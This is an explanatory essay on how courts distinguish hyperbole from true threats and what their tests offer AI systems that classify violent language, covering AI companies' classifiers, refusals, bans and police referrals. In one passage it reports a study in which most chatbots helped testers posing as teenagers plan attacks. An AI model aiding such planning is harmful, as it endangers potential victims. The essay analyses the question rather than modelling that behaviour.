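# Telling hyperbole from genuine threats: what courts' tests offer AI systems

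## What must an AI system tell apart, and where does it have to decide?

The sentence "I'm going to kill him" can be an exaggeration, a line of dialogue, a threat or a statement of a plan, and the words alone are not enough to tell which. A woman who texts it to her sister after their brother eats her leftovers is using hyperbole, which is exaggeration that speaker and audience do not take literally. When a novelist gives the line to a character, no real person has declared anything. If someone sends the man himself "I'm going to kill you" and he is afraid to go home, it is a threat. A user who types the sentence to a chatbot, then asks for help working out when the man will be alone, may be stating a plan.

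Judges and police officers have long had to sort such sentences, and AI systems now do it too, on a much larger scale. Users type them to chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, and also paste in stories, group chats and emails that contain them. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) lists fictional, historical, political and personal talk of violence alongside the potentially dangerous kind, and says that the company trains ChatGPT to recognise the difference.

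### Meaning, intent and likelihood

The word "threat" combines three questions: what the words mean to someone who knows the context, what the speaker intends, and how likely violence is. In the leftovers case, all three answers are reassuring, so it is easy to forget that the questions are separate.

A bluff shows why an AI system must distinguish between what a message means, whether the recipient has reason to be afraid, what the writer intends, and how likely violence is. Suppose a man writes "Pay by Friday or I'll kill you" to someone who owes him money. He owns no weapon and has no plan beyond sending the message. The words express a threat, and the debtor has good reason to be frightened, but violence is unlikely. The man intends to cause fear but not to kill, so anyone who asks "did he mean it?" has to specify which intention they are asking about.

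A remark can also accidentally convey something its writer didn't intend, usually when it reaches people it was not written for. Suppose a football fan posts "I'm going to kill him" under a clip of a striker missing a penalty. The fan's friends read it as frustration, but the striker's mother, scrolling through hundreds of replies from strangers, may read it as a threat, whatever the fan intended.

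Some attackers never make a threat. *Protective Intelligence and Threat Assessment Investigations* (Fein and Vossekuil, 1998), a guide for US police, drew on a study of all 83 people known to have attacked, or come close to attacking, a prominent public figure in the United States between 1949 and 1996. None of the 43 who carried out an attack had communicated a direct threat to the target beforehand. Fewer than a tenth of the 83 had made a direct threat to either the target or a law enforcement agency. But about two-thirds had told relatives, friends or colleagues, or written in a diary, something suggesting that they were considering an attack.

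The study began with attackers, so it cannot show what share of people who make threats go on to attack. Its targets were presidents, judges and celebrities, not brothers and former partners. Fein and Vossekuil also note that a prompt response to a threat may have deterred many people, who would then be missing from the sample. Still, a system that looked only for direct threats would have missed nearly everyone in the study. The two-thirds figure is probably more useful to the maker of a chatbot, because typing to a chatbot is more like keeping a diary or talking to a friend than writing to the target.

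Fein and Vossekuil also helped write a 1995 paper for the US National Institute of Justice, which distinguished making a threat from posing one. In a passage reprinted in J. J. Keller's *Workplace Violence*, they observe that many people who make threats do not pose them, and that some people who pose threats never make them. In their 1998 guide, they suggest that people who threaten without meaning to attack may want help or attention, may be venting anger or distress, or may be asking someone to stop them. They still tell investigators to look into every threat. The US Secret Service, which protects the president, uses a similar distinction today. According to Police1's *How the Secret Service investigates threats before they become attacks*, each of its protective cases starts from whether a person has the intent and the capability to carry out violence. How alarming the words sound is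 at most evidence of intent and capability.

An AI system reading a conversation can answer some of the three questions better than others. Much of the evidence for what a statement means is in the text, such as the leftovers, the chapter heading or the friend's "lol" in reply. The system can only infer intent. Likelihood depends on facts the user may not mention, such as whether the speaker owns a gun, knows where the other man lives or has hurt someone before. OpenAI says it keeps its criteria for going to the police flexible because a user may never discuss the target, means and timing of an attack with ChatGPT.

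### The decisions, and who takes them

An AI company has to decide how to respond to a possible threat, but it doesn't have to settle once and for all whether a sentence "is a threat". The company or its software can do five things: label the text, choose a reply, refuse help, restrict the user's account, and report the user to the police (a referral). Different parts of the system make these decisions, at different speeds and with different information.

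**Labelling** is the work of a classifier, a program, often itself a language model, that assigns a label such as "threat" to a text. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes a set of Claude models that run alongside the main conversation, each prompted or specially trained to detect a particular kind of harm. OpenAI uses classifiers and reasoning models, but also blocklists and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known harmful files. Blocklists and hash-matching are of little use here. A blocklist containing "kill" would flag the sister, the novelist, the man who sends the message and the man with the plan alike, and hash-matching finds only copies of files already catalogued.

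The same model can also both talk to the user and classify the conversation. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) explain how Anthropic does this in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*. After each of Claude's replies, the system appends a short instruction to assess the safety of the conversation. Claude then states whether the user made a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm it involved and whether Claude refused, and adds a priority score for human review and a one-sentence explanation. On Claude Fable 5, this method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of 1%. Those figures cover misuse of every kind and measure agreement with another classifier, so they do not show how often either is right about a threat. At that false-positive rate, a million harmless conversations would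 produce about ten thousand flags, so a priority score would help reviewers decide which to read first.

**Replying.** The reply is what affects the user, and the main model chooses it within seconds, usually without a human involved. It can laugh along about the leftovers, continue the novel, ask what happened, or try to calm someone down and suggest a person to call. When a classifier flags a message, Anthropic can also add instructions to Claude's system prompt (the standing instructions that the model receives along with the user's words), which the company calls response steering. What the user said earlier may matter too. OpenAI announced on October 30, 2026 that ChatGPT would be more cautious with information that could be misused when a user's recent chats show warning signs of violence, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). Under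 that rule, two people could type the same sentence and question and get different answers because of their recent chats.

**Refusing.** A refusal is often closer to a judgment of the request than of the user. Someone who writes "I'm going to kill him, he ate my lasagne, what else can I make with this ricotta?" should get a recipe. Someone who asks for an untraceable poison should be refused, however politely they ask and whether or not they have threatened anybody. The main model makes most of these refusals, though in a narrow set of cases Anthropic's classifiers can stop Claude from responding at all. Some newer limits deliberately ignore intent. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI's restrictions on reconstructing past mass attacks apply whatever the user's age or reason for asking. Under Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026), in force since November 12, being blocked does not by itself mean that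 the user has broken the rules.

Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that ChatGPT will also be able to end a conversation in which the user has become fixated on violence, a step beyond refusing a single request. That decision depends on a pattern across many messages, which no classifier could find by reading "I'm going to kill him" in isolation.

When deciding whether to restrict an account, a company judges the user as well as the text. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids using its products to facilitate or promote violence or intimidation, and the penalties for suspected violations range from a warning to throttling, suspension or termination. At OpenAI, trained staff assess flagged accounts in context, including the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time, because, the company says, automated systems can detect signals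 without fully capturing "intent or nuance". An earlier OpenAI statement, *Helping people when they need it most*, described a small team authorised to ban users who were planning to harm others.

Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 11.4 million banned accounts between January and June 2026, or roughly 63,000 a day. At that volume, software rather than a person presumably handles most bans. The total covers violations of every kind, including use from unsupported countries, and the company does not say how many involved threats.

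**Reporting to the police.** At OpenAI, human reviewers make this decision. When a case shows signs of serious real-world harm, staff investigate further using structured criteria, and mental health and behavioural experts advise on difficult cases. The company notifies the police if it finds an "imminent and credible" risk to others. Rijo reports more than 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026 and notes that OpenAI gave no baseline for comparison. *‘You are never truly anonymous’* (Constantin, 2026) reported in October that Anthropic also makes referrals. Brinsa (2026), in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, pieces together a similar process at Anthropic, in which automated monitoring flags a chat, a human team reads it and the company decides whether to report it. Brinsa objects that Anthropic has published no threshold for that decision.

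Because software screens conversations first, reviewers mostly see what it has flagged. Their judgement is the most careful in the process, but it mainly corrects false alarms, since they will probably never learn of a threat that the classifier missed.

### Two kinds of mistake

Over-enforcement means treating harmless speech as a threat, as when the woman with the missing leftovers loses her account. Under-enforcement means treating a genuine threat as harmless, as when a user announces that he will kill a colleague and then asks when the office empties, and the chatbot answers as it would for a cleaner planning a shift.

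Both kinds of error happen, although the public evidence on each is thin. Anthropic received 398,000 appeals against bans in the first half of 2026 and overturned 42,000 bans, about one for every nine or ten appeals. Some bans are therefore mistaken, but again the figures cover every reason for a ban. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tested ten chatbots with CNN in a study published in March 2026. Its researchers posed as teenagers who were planning attacks and asked about locations and weapons. Eight of the ten chatbots were typically willing to help, according to the summary in beSpacific's *Killer Apps*, and nine failed to discourage the would-be attackers reliably. Developers have since replaced many of the models involved. The test also covered only the chatbots' replies, so it could not show whether a classifier had flagged the chats or whether a human reviewer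 would have acted on them.

What counts as a mistake depends on the decision. Suppose a user writes "I'm going to kill him" about a stepfather and adds nothing else. Asking what happened does little or no harm if the user was exaggerating, and it may bring out the missing context if not. Sending police to the house on the same evidence could seriously harm someone who was only venting. But waiting can be far worse, and the shooting at Tumbler Ridge in British Columbia has made AI companies much more conscious of that. Insurance Business' *Most AI chatbots aid in planning violent attacks* noted that the perpetrator reportedly used ChatGPT in planning it. When a company has only one ambiguous sentence to go on, it can reasonably have the AI ask a question before anyone calls the police.

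Courts have been choosing between these errors for much longer, and they disagree about which test to use. An objective test asks how a reasonable person who knows the context would understand the words, while a subjective test asks what the speaker intended, knew or was aware of. US courts use such tests to identify a "true threat", a serious expression of intent to commit unlawful violence. A speaker can make a true threat without planning to carry it out, so the man who is owed money could be found to have made one under both tests even if he never hurt anyone.

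## What have courts looked at to tell exaggeration from threat?

US courts decide whether words are a true threat largely by the setting in which they were said, a practice that goes back to a case about a political rally. At the rally, held on the grounds of the Washington Monument on August 27, 1966, 18-year-old Robert Watts joined a small discussion group on police brutality. Someone suggested that the young people there should get more education before expressing their views. Watts answered that he had received his draft classification and had to report for a physical on Monday, but was not going. If they ever made him carry a rifle, he said, "the first man I want to get in my sights is L. B. J.", meaning President Lyndon B. Johnson. An Army counter-intelligence investigator was listening. A jury convicted Watts under a 1917 law against threatening the president, and an appeals court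 upheld the conviction two to one.

In *Watts v. United States* (1969), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed the conviction in a short unsigned opinion. The justices called the remark "political hyperbole" and pointed to the debate in which Watts made it, the condition he attached to it and his listeners' reaction. According to his lawyer, both Watts and the crowd had laughed. The justices added that political language is often "vituperative, abusive, and inexact". They ordered an acquittal rather than a new trial because they did not see how anyone could read the remark in context as anything but hyperbole.

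Watts's condition helped him because it was an event he had just vowed would never happen, and he demanded nothing of Johnson. A creditor who writes "Pay by Friday or I'll kill you" also attaches a condition, but his makes the message worse because it is a demand, and the debtor gets hurt if he fails to meet it. A classifier that learned to treat any condition as a sign of exaggeration would therefore miss many extortion threats.

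Justice William O. Douglas agreed with the result and gave examples of judges ignoring the setting in which words were spoken. One was Walter Walker, a 15th-century innkeeper who promised to make his son "heir to the Crown", meaning his inn of that name. Walker was reportedly convicted of imagining the king's death and executed. Douglas also cited a 1918 case in which judges upheld the conviction of a man who wished President Wilson in hell and said he would put him there if he had the power.

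### Jokes that reach the wrong reader

Watts spoke to a crowd in person, so the court could consider his listeners' laughter. Online, the reader most worried by a joke may not see it until days later. In January 2010, snow closed Robin Hood Airport in northern England. Paul Chambers, who was due to fly from there, complained to his roughly 600 Twitter followers. He gave the airport "a week and a bit" to sort itself out, "otherwise I'm blowing the airport sky high!!" A duty manager at the airport found the post five days later. The airport's security manager graded the threat as not credible but passed it to the police, as procedure required, and officers arrested Chambers. Magistrates convicted him of sending a message of a "menacing character", an offence under the Communications Act 2003. The Crown Court upheld the conviction, finding that any ordinary person would be alarmed.

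In *Chambers v DPP* (2012), the High Court of England and Wales quashed Chambers's conviction. It held that a message is not menacing if it creates no fear or apprehension in the people who receive it or could reasonably be expected to see it. None of Chambers's followers had been alarmed. The judges also thought it odd for a bomber to identify himself and give hundreds of people ample time to report him, and they thought the wording and punctuation did not fit a serious warning.

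Chambers's post, like the creditor's message, contains a demand, a deadline and an "otherwise". It was a joke because the punishment was out of proportion to the grievance and he posted it publicly under his own name. Most of that is visible in the post itself, so a capable language model should be able to recognize it. Still, two courts asked roughly the same question about the same short message and gave opposite answers.

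A Missouri appeals court also drew the context from the messages themselves. In *State v. Metzinger* (2015), the defendant had posted tweets around a baseball World Series between St. Louis and Boston, alluding to the pressure-cooker bombs used at the Boston Marathon. One advertised his flat to Boston visitors, adding "Pressure cooker sold separately." The judges called the tweets tasteless but held that they were sports trash talk on their face. The tweets carried hashtags such as #WorldSeries and #GoCards.

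The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog written mostly by law professors, discusses *Metzinger* and *Watts* together in *Were Statements in Roblox Chats About "Deal[ing] a Grievous Wound"*. It notes that judges rarely rule that such words are clearly a joke, hyperbole or role-play, and more often leave the decision to a jury. The leading opinions are therefore a slightly misleading sample, since they include the cases clear enough for a judge to end.

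### Threatening people and urging others on

US courts use a different test for violent speech aimed at people who might carry out the violence. Under *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the First Amendment protects advocacy of violence unless it is directed to producing imminent lawless action and is likely to produce it. Applying that test in *Hess v. Indiana* (1973), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of an antiwar protester who had yelled "We'll take the fucking street later (or again)".

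Unlike incitement, a threat is usually heard by its possible victim, and the fear it causes is part of the harm. A threat can therefore concern next year, or come from someone with no means of carrying it out. If a man shouts "Get him, he's in there!" to an armed crowd outside a house, a court would ask whether he was inciting them. If he writes "I'll kill you when you get out of prison" to a prisoner, the harm need not be imminent, and the court would ask how the words would be understood in context.

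Charles Evers's speeches were hard to classify as either exaggeration or threat. Evers was field secretary of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, and from 1966 he helped lead a boycott of white merchants in Claiborne County, Mississippi. Watchers noted who broke the boycott, and organisers read the names aloud at meetings in a church. A local paper also printed them. Somebody fired birdshot at the houses of two boycott breakers, and somebody threw a brick through a windshield. In April 1969 Evers told several hundred people that if any of them were caught going into the "racist stores", "we're gonna break your damn neck". His audience included both potential boycott breakers and people who might have attacked them.

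The merchants sued for their lost business and won damages in Mississippi. The U.S. Supreme Court threw out the award in *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware Co.* (1982), holding that Evers's "emotionally charged rhetoric" stayed within what *Brandenburg* protects. No violence followed the speeches, and apart from the speeches themselves there was no evidence that he had authorised or directly threatened any. Because Evers was not liable, the Court held that the NAACP could not be liable for his acts either.

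The plaintiffs were shopkeepers who had lost trade, so the justices did not have to decide whether a frightened shopper could have called the speech a threat. Twenty years later, judges of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, considered that question and called the "break your neck" lines "hyperbolic vernacular". Evers had improvised the lines and surrounded them with support for non-violent action. He had not singled anyone out. Nobody connected with the NAACP had a record of breaking necks, and listeners kept shopping at the boycotted stores.

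The shopping is probably the best of this evidence because it shows what people did, not just how they looked at the time. The point about the NAACP's record is a little generous, given the birdshot and the published names. A boycott breaker who had heard her own name read out in church might have found the statement more threatening than the judges did.

### Threats that depend on history

In *Virginia v. Black* (2003), the U.S. Supreme Court defined a true threat as a statement in which the speaker "means to communicate a serious expression of an intent to commit" unlawful violence against a particular person or group. Courts still quote this definition. The speaker need not intend to carry out the violence, so a bluff like the creditor's can qualify. The justices reasoned that a ban on threats protects people from fear and the disruption it causes, as well as from the violence itself.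 Lower courts disagreed about what "means to communicate" required a speaker to have had in mind, and the justices returned to that question in *Elonis* (2015) and *Counterman* (2023).

The word "expression" separates a threat from speech that is merely frightening. The Ninth Circuit judges gave the example of a doctor who tells a patient, "You have cancer and will die within six months." The patient may be terrified, but the doctor has not expressed an intention to do anything.

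*Black* arose from two cross burnings, one at a Ku Klux Klan rally and the other outside an African American's house, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia. At the trial of Barry Black, who led the rally, the judge told the jury that it could infer an intent to intimidate from the burning alone. The Supreme Court held that states may punish cross burning meant to intimidate, but may not let juries infer that intent from the burning alone. Teaching American History's *Virginia v. Black* reports that the justices overturned Black's conviction and sent the other two defendants' case back to the state court. A burning cross outside someone's house can be a threat to the people inside, but at a rally it may be an ugly declaration of belief.

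In Oregon, by contrast, activists frightened doctors with posters that contained no threatening sentence. In 1993 and 1994 gunmen murdered David Gunn, George Patterson and John Britton, who were all connected with abortion clinics. Before each murder, someone circulated a "WANTED" or "unWANTED" poster about the victim. In January 1995 the American Coalition of Life Activists (ACLA), a group that split from other anti-abortion campaigners because it would not condemn such killings, presented a poster headed "GUILTY". The poster listed thirteen doctors, some with home addresses, and offered $5,000 for information leading to their arrest, conviction and loss of licence. The next day the FBI offered the doctors protection and advised them to wear bulletproof vests.

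A second poster identified Dr. Robert Crist, who then stopped practising for a while because he feared for his life. A website called the Nuremberg Files listed about 200 people as "abortionists". Its key explained that a name in black meant the person was still working, grey meant wounded, and a line through the name meant dead.

Four doctors and two clinics sued the American Coalition of Life Activists (ACLA) over its posters under a 1994 clinic-access law, which allows a civil claim against anyone who intimidates abortion providers by a "threat of force". The jury found for the doctors and clinics. In *Planned Parenthood of the Columbia/Willamette, Inc. v. American Coalition of Life Activists* (2002), the Ninth Circuit majority agreed with ACLA that the posters contained no threatening language but upheld the finding of liability. The vote was six to five, according to Women's eNews' *Anti-Abortion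 Leader Loses Two Court Fights* (2002).

The majority asked whether a reasonable person would foresee that the doctors would take the posters as a serious expression of intent to harm them. By 1995 everyone involved knew the pattern of posters being followed by murders. Warren Hern, one of the doctors named, understood the message as "Do what we tell you to do, or we will kill you." An ACLA director testified that he would have been afraid too in the doctors' place.

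Judge Alex Kozinski, one of the dissenters, and two Ninth Circuit colleagues had thrown out the $107 million verdict in *Planned Parenthood v. American Coalition of Life Activists* in 2001, before the larger panel reheard the case. In a passage quoted by the Guttmacher Institute, he wrote that the law may not punish political speech merely for making it more likely that "an unrelated third party" will one day hurt somebody. According to the 2002 majority, the dissenters would have required that speakers intend to carry out the threat or control those who will, or would have exempted public speech from the test. The majority replied that either change would leave people exposed to the fear that the law on threats is meant to prevent.

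The two sides disagreed about whom the doctors had reason to fear. If they had reason to fear ACLA or people working with it, the posters fit the definition in *Black*. If they had reason to fear strangers whom the posters might inspire, the case looks more like incitement, and *Brandenburg* would almost certainly protect the posters because they did not call for imminent lawless action. The facts did not fit neatly into either category. Paul Hill helped prepare the poster about Britton and then killed him, and several of the defendants signed a petition supporting Hill. But Hill was not a defendant, and the Ninth Circuit did not require proof that ACLA had arranged any of the murders.

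The dissenters' reading fits the words "intent to commit" better, because a speaker normally expresses his own intentions. But the majority better described the situation of the doctors on the poster. A doctor could not tell whether the next gunman would be a member of the group or an admirer, and the answer would have made little difference to the decision to wear a bulletproof vest.

### Role-play, and evidence that the audience never saw

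*United States v. Burger* (Fifth Circuit, 2026), a prosecution over chats on the online gaming platform Roblox, tests the same ideas in a setting where many people pretend. The court describes a user-made virtual church where players' avatars walked around and argued. Some players dressed as Nazi officers and denied the Holocaust, and others discussed violent jihad. It was unclear whether the typical player believed what he said.

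James Burger, an 18-year-old from Texas, allegedly told other players there in January 2025 that he had guns in case the authorities came for him. He said he was ready to "detonate what I've prepared" and "take many with me". Two days later, using a different avatar, he spoke of attacking a Christian concert in April to "deal a grievous wound upon the followers of the Cross". Another player promised to pray for him.

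Two users, one in Pennsylvania and one in Nevada, reported him to the FBI. A keylogger his uncle had installed recorded a third message, which gave a date in the Islamic calendar that prosecutors say corresponds to April 12. They also say a Christian concert was scheduled in Austin that day.

District Judge Alan Albright dismissed the charges in December 2025. He held that no reasonable juror could find a true threat, because the statements were not specific and Burger had made them in character, among other people playing characters. He also refused to consider what investigators had learned outside Roblox. He reasoned that a listener's fear has to be based on what the listener knows, and none of the players had seen Burger's search history.

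On March 19, 2026, the Fifth Circuit reversed the dismissal without finding that Burger had made a threat. It held that the effect of the role-playing setting was a disputed question of fact, which a jury should decide after hearing from witnesses such as the two users who reported Burger. According to the prosecution, the Pennsylvania user was an experienced player who could tell role-play from serious talk, and the Nevada user believed that Burger was neither acting nor trolling.

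The judges wrote that speaking on Roblox "does not categorically immunize someone from the criminal code". They also said that a missing time, place or target matters only so far as it would make a reasonable listener doubt that violence will follow.

The appeals judges noted that Albright had excluded the outside evidence but did not expressly rule on it themselves. His reasoning is sound on what the words meant to other players, since a search that nobody saw cannot have changed how anyone understood them. It is less convincing on whether the speaker was aware of how threatening he sounded, which prosecutors in the Fifth Circuit must also prove.

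The list of evidence reprinted by The Volokh Conspiracy includes a December 2024 message in which Burger warned someone on Roblox that discussing "the matter" was "very unsafe" and would make the authorities suspicious. If the two conversations were about similar things, that suggests he knew outsiders might take such talk seriously. The list also includes bomb-making instructions that he allegedly sent to another user, and the fact that his uncle had moved firearms out of the house. All of this would help someone assess how dangerous Burger was, whether or not a jury may hear it as evidence of what his words meant.

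The keylogger captured only what Burger typed, so the court had no record of who else was in the virtual church, what they had said to him or how they responded. A classifier that receives a single message without the rest of the thread lacks the same information.

### The cues

Some courts have listed factors to consider. In a case about a protester who had told Dr. Crist to "remember Dr. Gunn", the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court in the Midwest, considered how Dr. Crist and other listeners reacted, whether the protester addressed him directly, whether she had said similar things to him before, and whether he had reason to think her prone to violence. The court said that the list was not exhaustive and that no single factor was decisive.

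A person's history can also count in his favour. In 2011 the Fifth Circuit upheld the dismissal of charges against a bankrupt man who had asked, in an email about paying for his antidepressants, "suppose I become 'homicidal'?" The judges noted his documented habit of coarse and hyperbolic language.

The table combines the cues from these cases. "From the text" assumes that the reader has the whole thread, including replies. Cues such as "lol" or "in my novel" are much easier to fake than a year of peaceful dealings with the person named.

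| Cue | How it has counted | Can a reader get it from the text alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | An event the speaker rules out suggests exaggeration; a demand on the victim suggests a threat | Mostly. Whether the condition is likely to be met may need outside facts |
| Audience | Friends, fellow fans and a rally crowd point one way, the target himself the other | Sometimes. A group chat shows who is in it, but a public post does not show who will read it |
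| Reaction | Laughter and continued shopping helped speakers; bulletproof vests and calls to the FBI counted against them | Written replies, yes. Laughter in a room and what people did afterwards, no |
| Specificity | A time, place or method makes the words easier to take seriously, though a vague threat can still be a threat | Yes, but checking that the concert exists needs outside facts |
| Target | Naming a person or printing an address counts for more than speaking of a crowd | Usually. Whether the person named is real, or lives at that address, needs outside facts |
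| Medium | Judges may read a line in a play differently from the same line in an anonymous voicemail | Partly. Hashtags and script layout help, but copying a message out of a game or poster can remove the setting |
| History between the parties | Earlier murders turned a poster into a threat; a habit of wild talk made an email less alarming | Rarely, unless somebody in the thread mentions it |

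## Whose understanding counts, the speaker's or a reasonable listener's?

Conditional wording, a laughing crowd or a string of earlier murders helps a court decide how listeners would take someone's words, but may reveal little about how the speaker understood them. Until 2023, most US courts did not require prosecutors to prove the speaker's understanding, so he could go to prison over a sentence he believed was harmless if a reasonable person would have found it threatening. The U.S. Supreme Court now requires proof of some awareness on the speaker's part, though the justices disagreed over how much to demand.

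### Four states of mind

Suppose Dan and Mark are closing their landscaping business, and last week Dan shoved Mark against the van in an argument about money. Mark still has to sign some papers. Dan messages him on Facebook, "I'm coming round tonight to finish this." Mark locks the door and calls his brother. Suppose too that a jury would find that a reasonable person who knew about the shove would read the message as a serious threat of violence.

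If Dan was thinking only of the papers, he was negligent, meaning he failed to notice a risk that a reasonable person would have noticed. If he reread the message, saw a substantial risk that Mark would expect another fight, and sent it anyway, he was reckless. If he was practically certain that Mark would take it as a threat, he acted with knowledge, even if he would rather Mark didn't. If he wanted to frighten Mark so that he would sign, he acted with purpose.

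| What Dan was thinking | State of mind | Objective test | Recklessness required | Knowledge or purpose required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only about the papers | Negligence | Guilty | Not guilty | Not guilty |
| Mark may well take this as a threat, but I'll send it | Recklessness | Guilty | Guilty | Not guilty |
| Mark is certain to take this as a threat | Knowledge | Guilty | Guilty | Guilty |
| I want Mark to be afraid | Purpose | Guilty | Guilty | Guilty |

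None of these rows depends on Dan planning to hit anyone. But if the two men had never quarrelled and Mark was expecting Dan with the papers, no reasonable person would see a threat in the message. Dan would be not guilty under every test, even if he secretly hoped to scare Mark.

Dan sends the same seven words in every row, so neither Mark nor a classifier that reads only the message can tell which row applies. A prosecutor would need other evidence, such as a remark he made to a friend, a deleted draft, or what Dan did when Mark wrote back in a panic.

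### Elonis and the rap lyrics

After his wife left him in May 2010, Anthony Elonis began posting violent lyrics on Facebook under the name "Tone Dougie". In one post, quoted in Washington University Political Review's *Elonis v. United States* (2015), he told her to fold up her protection order and put it in her pocket, then asked, "Is it thick enough to stop a bullet?" Drexel University's case summary, *Elonis v. United States*, describes other posts about wanting her "head on a stick", shooting up a kindergarten and killing an FBI agent.

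Elonis called the writing therapeutic and compared it to the rapper Eminem's work. He often added disclaimers that the lyrics were fictitious. His wife and co-workers testified that they took the posts as serious threats and were frightened.

Prosecutors charged him under a federal law against sending threats across state lines. The trial judge told jurors to ask whether a reasonable person would foresee that readers would take the posts as a serious expression of an intention to injure or kill. In closing, the prosecution told them, "It doesn't matter what he thinks." The jury convicted him on four of five counts.

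The U.S. Supreme Court reversed, rejecting the view of nine federal appeals courts. Chief Justice Roberts (2015), in *Elonis v. United States*, reasoned that although the statute does not mention a mental state, courts presume that Congress means to punish only conscious wrongdoing. Posting is not a crime in itself. The threatening content made it one, so Elonis had to have some awareness that the content was threatening. Roberts thought the "reasonable person" standard belonged in civil suits, where people can be liable for harm they cause through carelessness.

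The majority held that negligence was not enough for a conviction and that knowledge or purpose was, but it declined to say whether recklessness would be enough, because neither side had briefed the question. It also did not rule on the First Amendment. Justice Samuel Alito would have settled both points, holding that recklessness is enough under the statute and that the Constitution allows it. Justice Clarence Thomas would have upheld the conviction, and he complained that the majority had left "everyone from appellate judges to everyday Facebook users" uncertain.

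Elonis's disclaimers both help and hurt his case. They make the posts look more like art, which helps him on how a reasonable reader would understand them. But he kept telling readers that his lyrics were fictitious, and in another post he explained that it was illegal for him to say he wanted to kill his wife, so it is hard to believe he never considered that readers might take him seriously. His conviction survived when the case went back to the lower court, according to the Alabama Political Reporter (2023).

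### Counterman and the singer

*Elonis* interpreted one federal statute, so states could keep the objective test for their own laws. Colorado kept it and used it against Billy Counterman. Between 2014 and 2016, he sent hundreds of Facebook messages to a local singer he had never met, identified in court papers as C.W. She never replied and repeatedly blocked him, but he opened new accounts and kept messaging her.

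Brusie's *The Mens Rea of True Threats* quotes several of the messages. Some were banal ("Good morning sweetheart"), while others suggested he was watching her ("Was that you in the white Jeep?"). The angriest included "Staying in cyber life is going to kill you" and "You're not being good for human relations. Die." C.W. had trouble sleeping, stopped walking alone and cancelled performances.

Few of these messages express an intention to do anything when read one at a time. "Die" is a wish, and the line about cyber life could almost be advice to spend less time online. They are much more frightening as a series from a stranger who has seen her car and won't accept being blocked.

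Colorado charged Counterman under a stalking law covering repeated communications that cause serious emotional distress and would cause it in a reasonable person. He argued that the First Amendment protected his messages because they were not true threats. The trial judge applied the objective test and let the case go to the jury. Welling (2024) wrote for the Colorado Court of Appeals, in *People v. Counterman*, that the trial judge had also barred Counterman from presenting any evidence of his intent and told jurors not to consider his mental state. They convicted him, and he received a sentence of four and a half years.

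On June 27, 2023, the U.S. Supreme Court threw out the judgment in *Counterman v. Colorado*. Seven justices thought the First Amendment requires proof of some culpable state of mind, according to *Supreme Court Clarifies "True Threats" First Amendment Exception*, a post on the legal blog Popehat. Five of them, in an opinion by Justice Elena Kagan, held that recklessness is enough. The prosecution must show that the speaker was aware that others could regard his statements as threatening violence and made them anyway.

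The majority kept the objective test and added a second step, although people sometimes describe this as replacing it with a subjective test. A jury must still find that the words were a threat, judged by what they convey to the recipient. The speaker's awareness matters only after that finding. A merely negligent speaker has still made a true threat, but the First Amendment protects him from punishment for it.

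The objective step still decides cases by itself. The Indiana Court of Appeals (2025) found that a man's March and April Facebook posts about his former workplace were not true threats, but that a June post, together with its comments, was. His state of mind when he wrote the March and April posts could not make them threats. The court reversed his intimidation convictions because it could not tell which posts the jury had relied on.

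### The fear of being misread

The majority's main reason for the second step was the chilling effect, in which a law against unprotected speech also scares people out of lawful speech. *Fear and Free Speech* (Norton, 2025) quotes Kagan's list of what a speaker might fear. He may misjudge whether his statement is a threat, the legal system may get it wrong, and even if he wins, he has to pay a lawyer. So he says less than the law allows. Making prosecutors prove awareness gives him some room for error, but it also lets some people who made real threats go free.

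The majority settled on recklessness because, in its view, a speaker who sees that he might seriously frighten someone and accepts the risk has done more than make a mistake. The justices borrowed the standard from defamation law, where a public official suing over a false story must show that the publisher knew it was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. They kept a higher standard for incitement because it is closer to political advocacy than threats are. Kagan conceded that a standard higher than recklessness would protect more speech and that a lower one would do more to counter threats.

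This argument has a weakness, which the choice of recklessness makes worse. The people most likely to censor themselves are those who stop to think about how a sentence will sound, but a speaker who sees a substantial risk that it will be taken as a threat and says it anyway is reckless. The rule therefore most clearly protects speakers who never considered the risk, and they weren't holding back in the first place. It still helps careful speakers somewhat, because prosecutors must prove that the speaker was aware of the risk, and a slight risk is not enough.

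Evidence that the objective test silenced anyone is also thin. Norton, who worked on Colorado's side of the case, points out that neither the majority nor Counterman's lawyers produced any. Justice Amy Coney Barrett noted in dissent that although most courts were already using objective tests, Counterman struggled to find prosecutions that had come close to punishing protected speech. Still, the fear has some basis. In England, Paul Chambers was convicted on an objective reading of his joke about blowing up an airport, and he waited more than two years for a higher court to overturn the conviction.

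Threats silence people too, and Norton's main complaint is that the majority discussed in detail only the speech that laws against threats deter. C.W. stopped performing, and in a survey Norton cites, 37% of the women journalists who had been threatened, harassed or attacked said they had avoided certain stories as a result. This evidence is better than any offered to show that those laws chill speech. But it is little help in estimating how many more threats people send when prosecutors have to prove recklessness instead of negligence. If, as is plausible, most people who threaten journalists know they sound threatening, the higher standard would make little difference to them.

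### How much awareness to require

In *Counterman v. Colorado*, Justice Sonia Sotomayor (2023) agreed that Counterman's conviction could not stand, but thought the majority had settled a question the case did not raise. She treated it as a stalking case. Someone who contacts a stranger hundreds of times, after she has blocked him, is unlikely to be convicted because of one clumsy sentence. She thought recklessness was "amply sufficient" for conduct like that. For a single statement punished only for its content, she would require purpose or knowledge, so Dan, who was reckless, would not be convicted.

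She argued partly from history. An English statute of 1754 punished people who "knowingly" sent letters threatening murder, and she found no line of cases treating accidental threats as crimes. *Virginia v. Black* had also defined true threats by what the speaker "means to communicate". Justice Neil Gorsuch joined her on the history and on treating stalking separately, but not in the parts of her opinion that developed a general intent requirement and compared threats with incitement.

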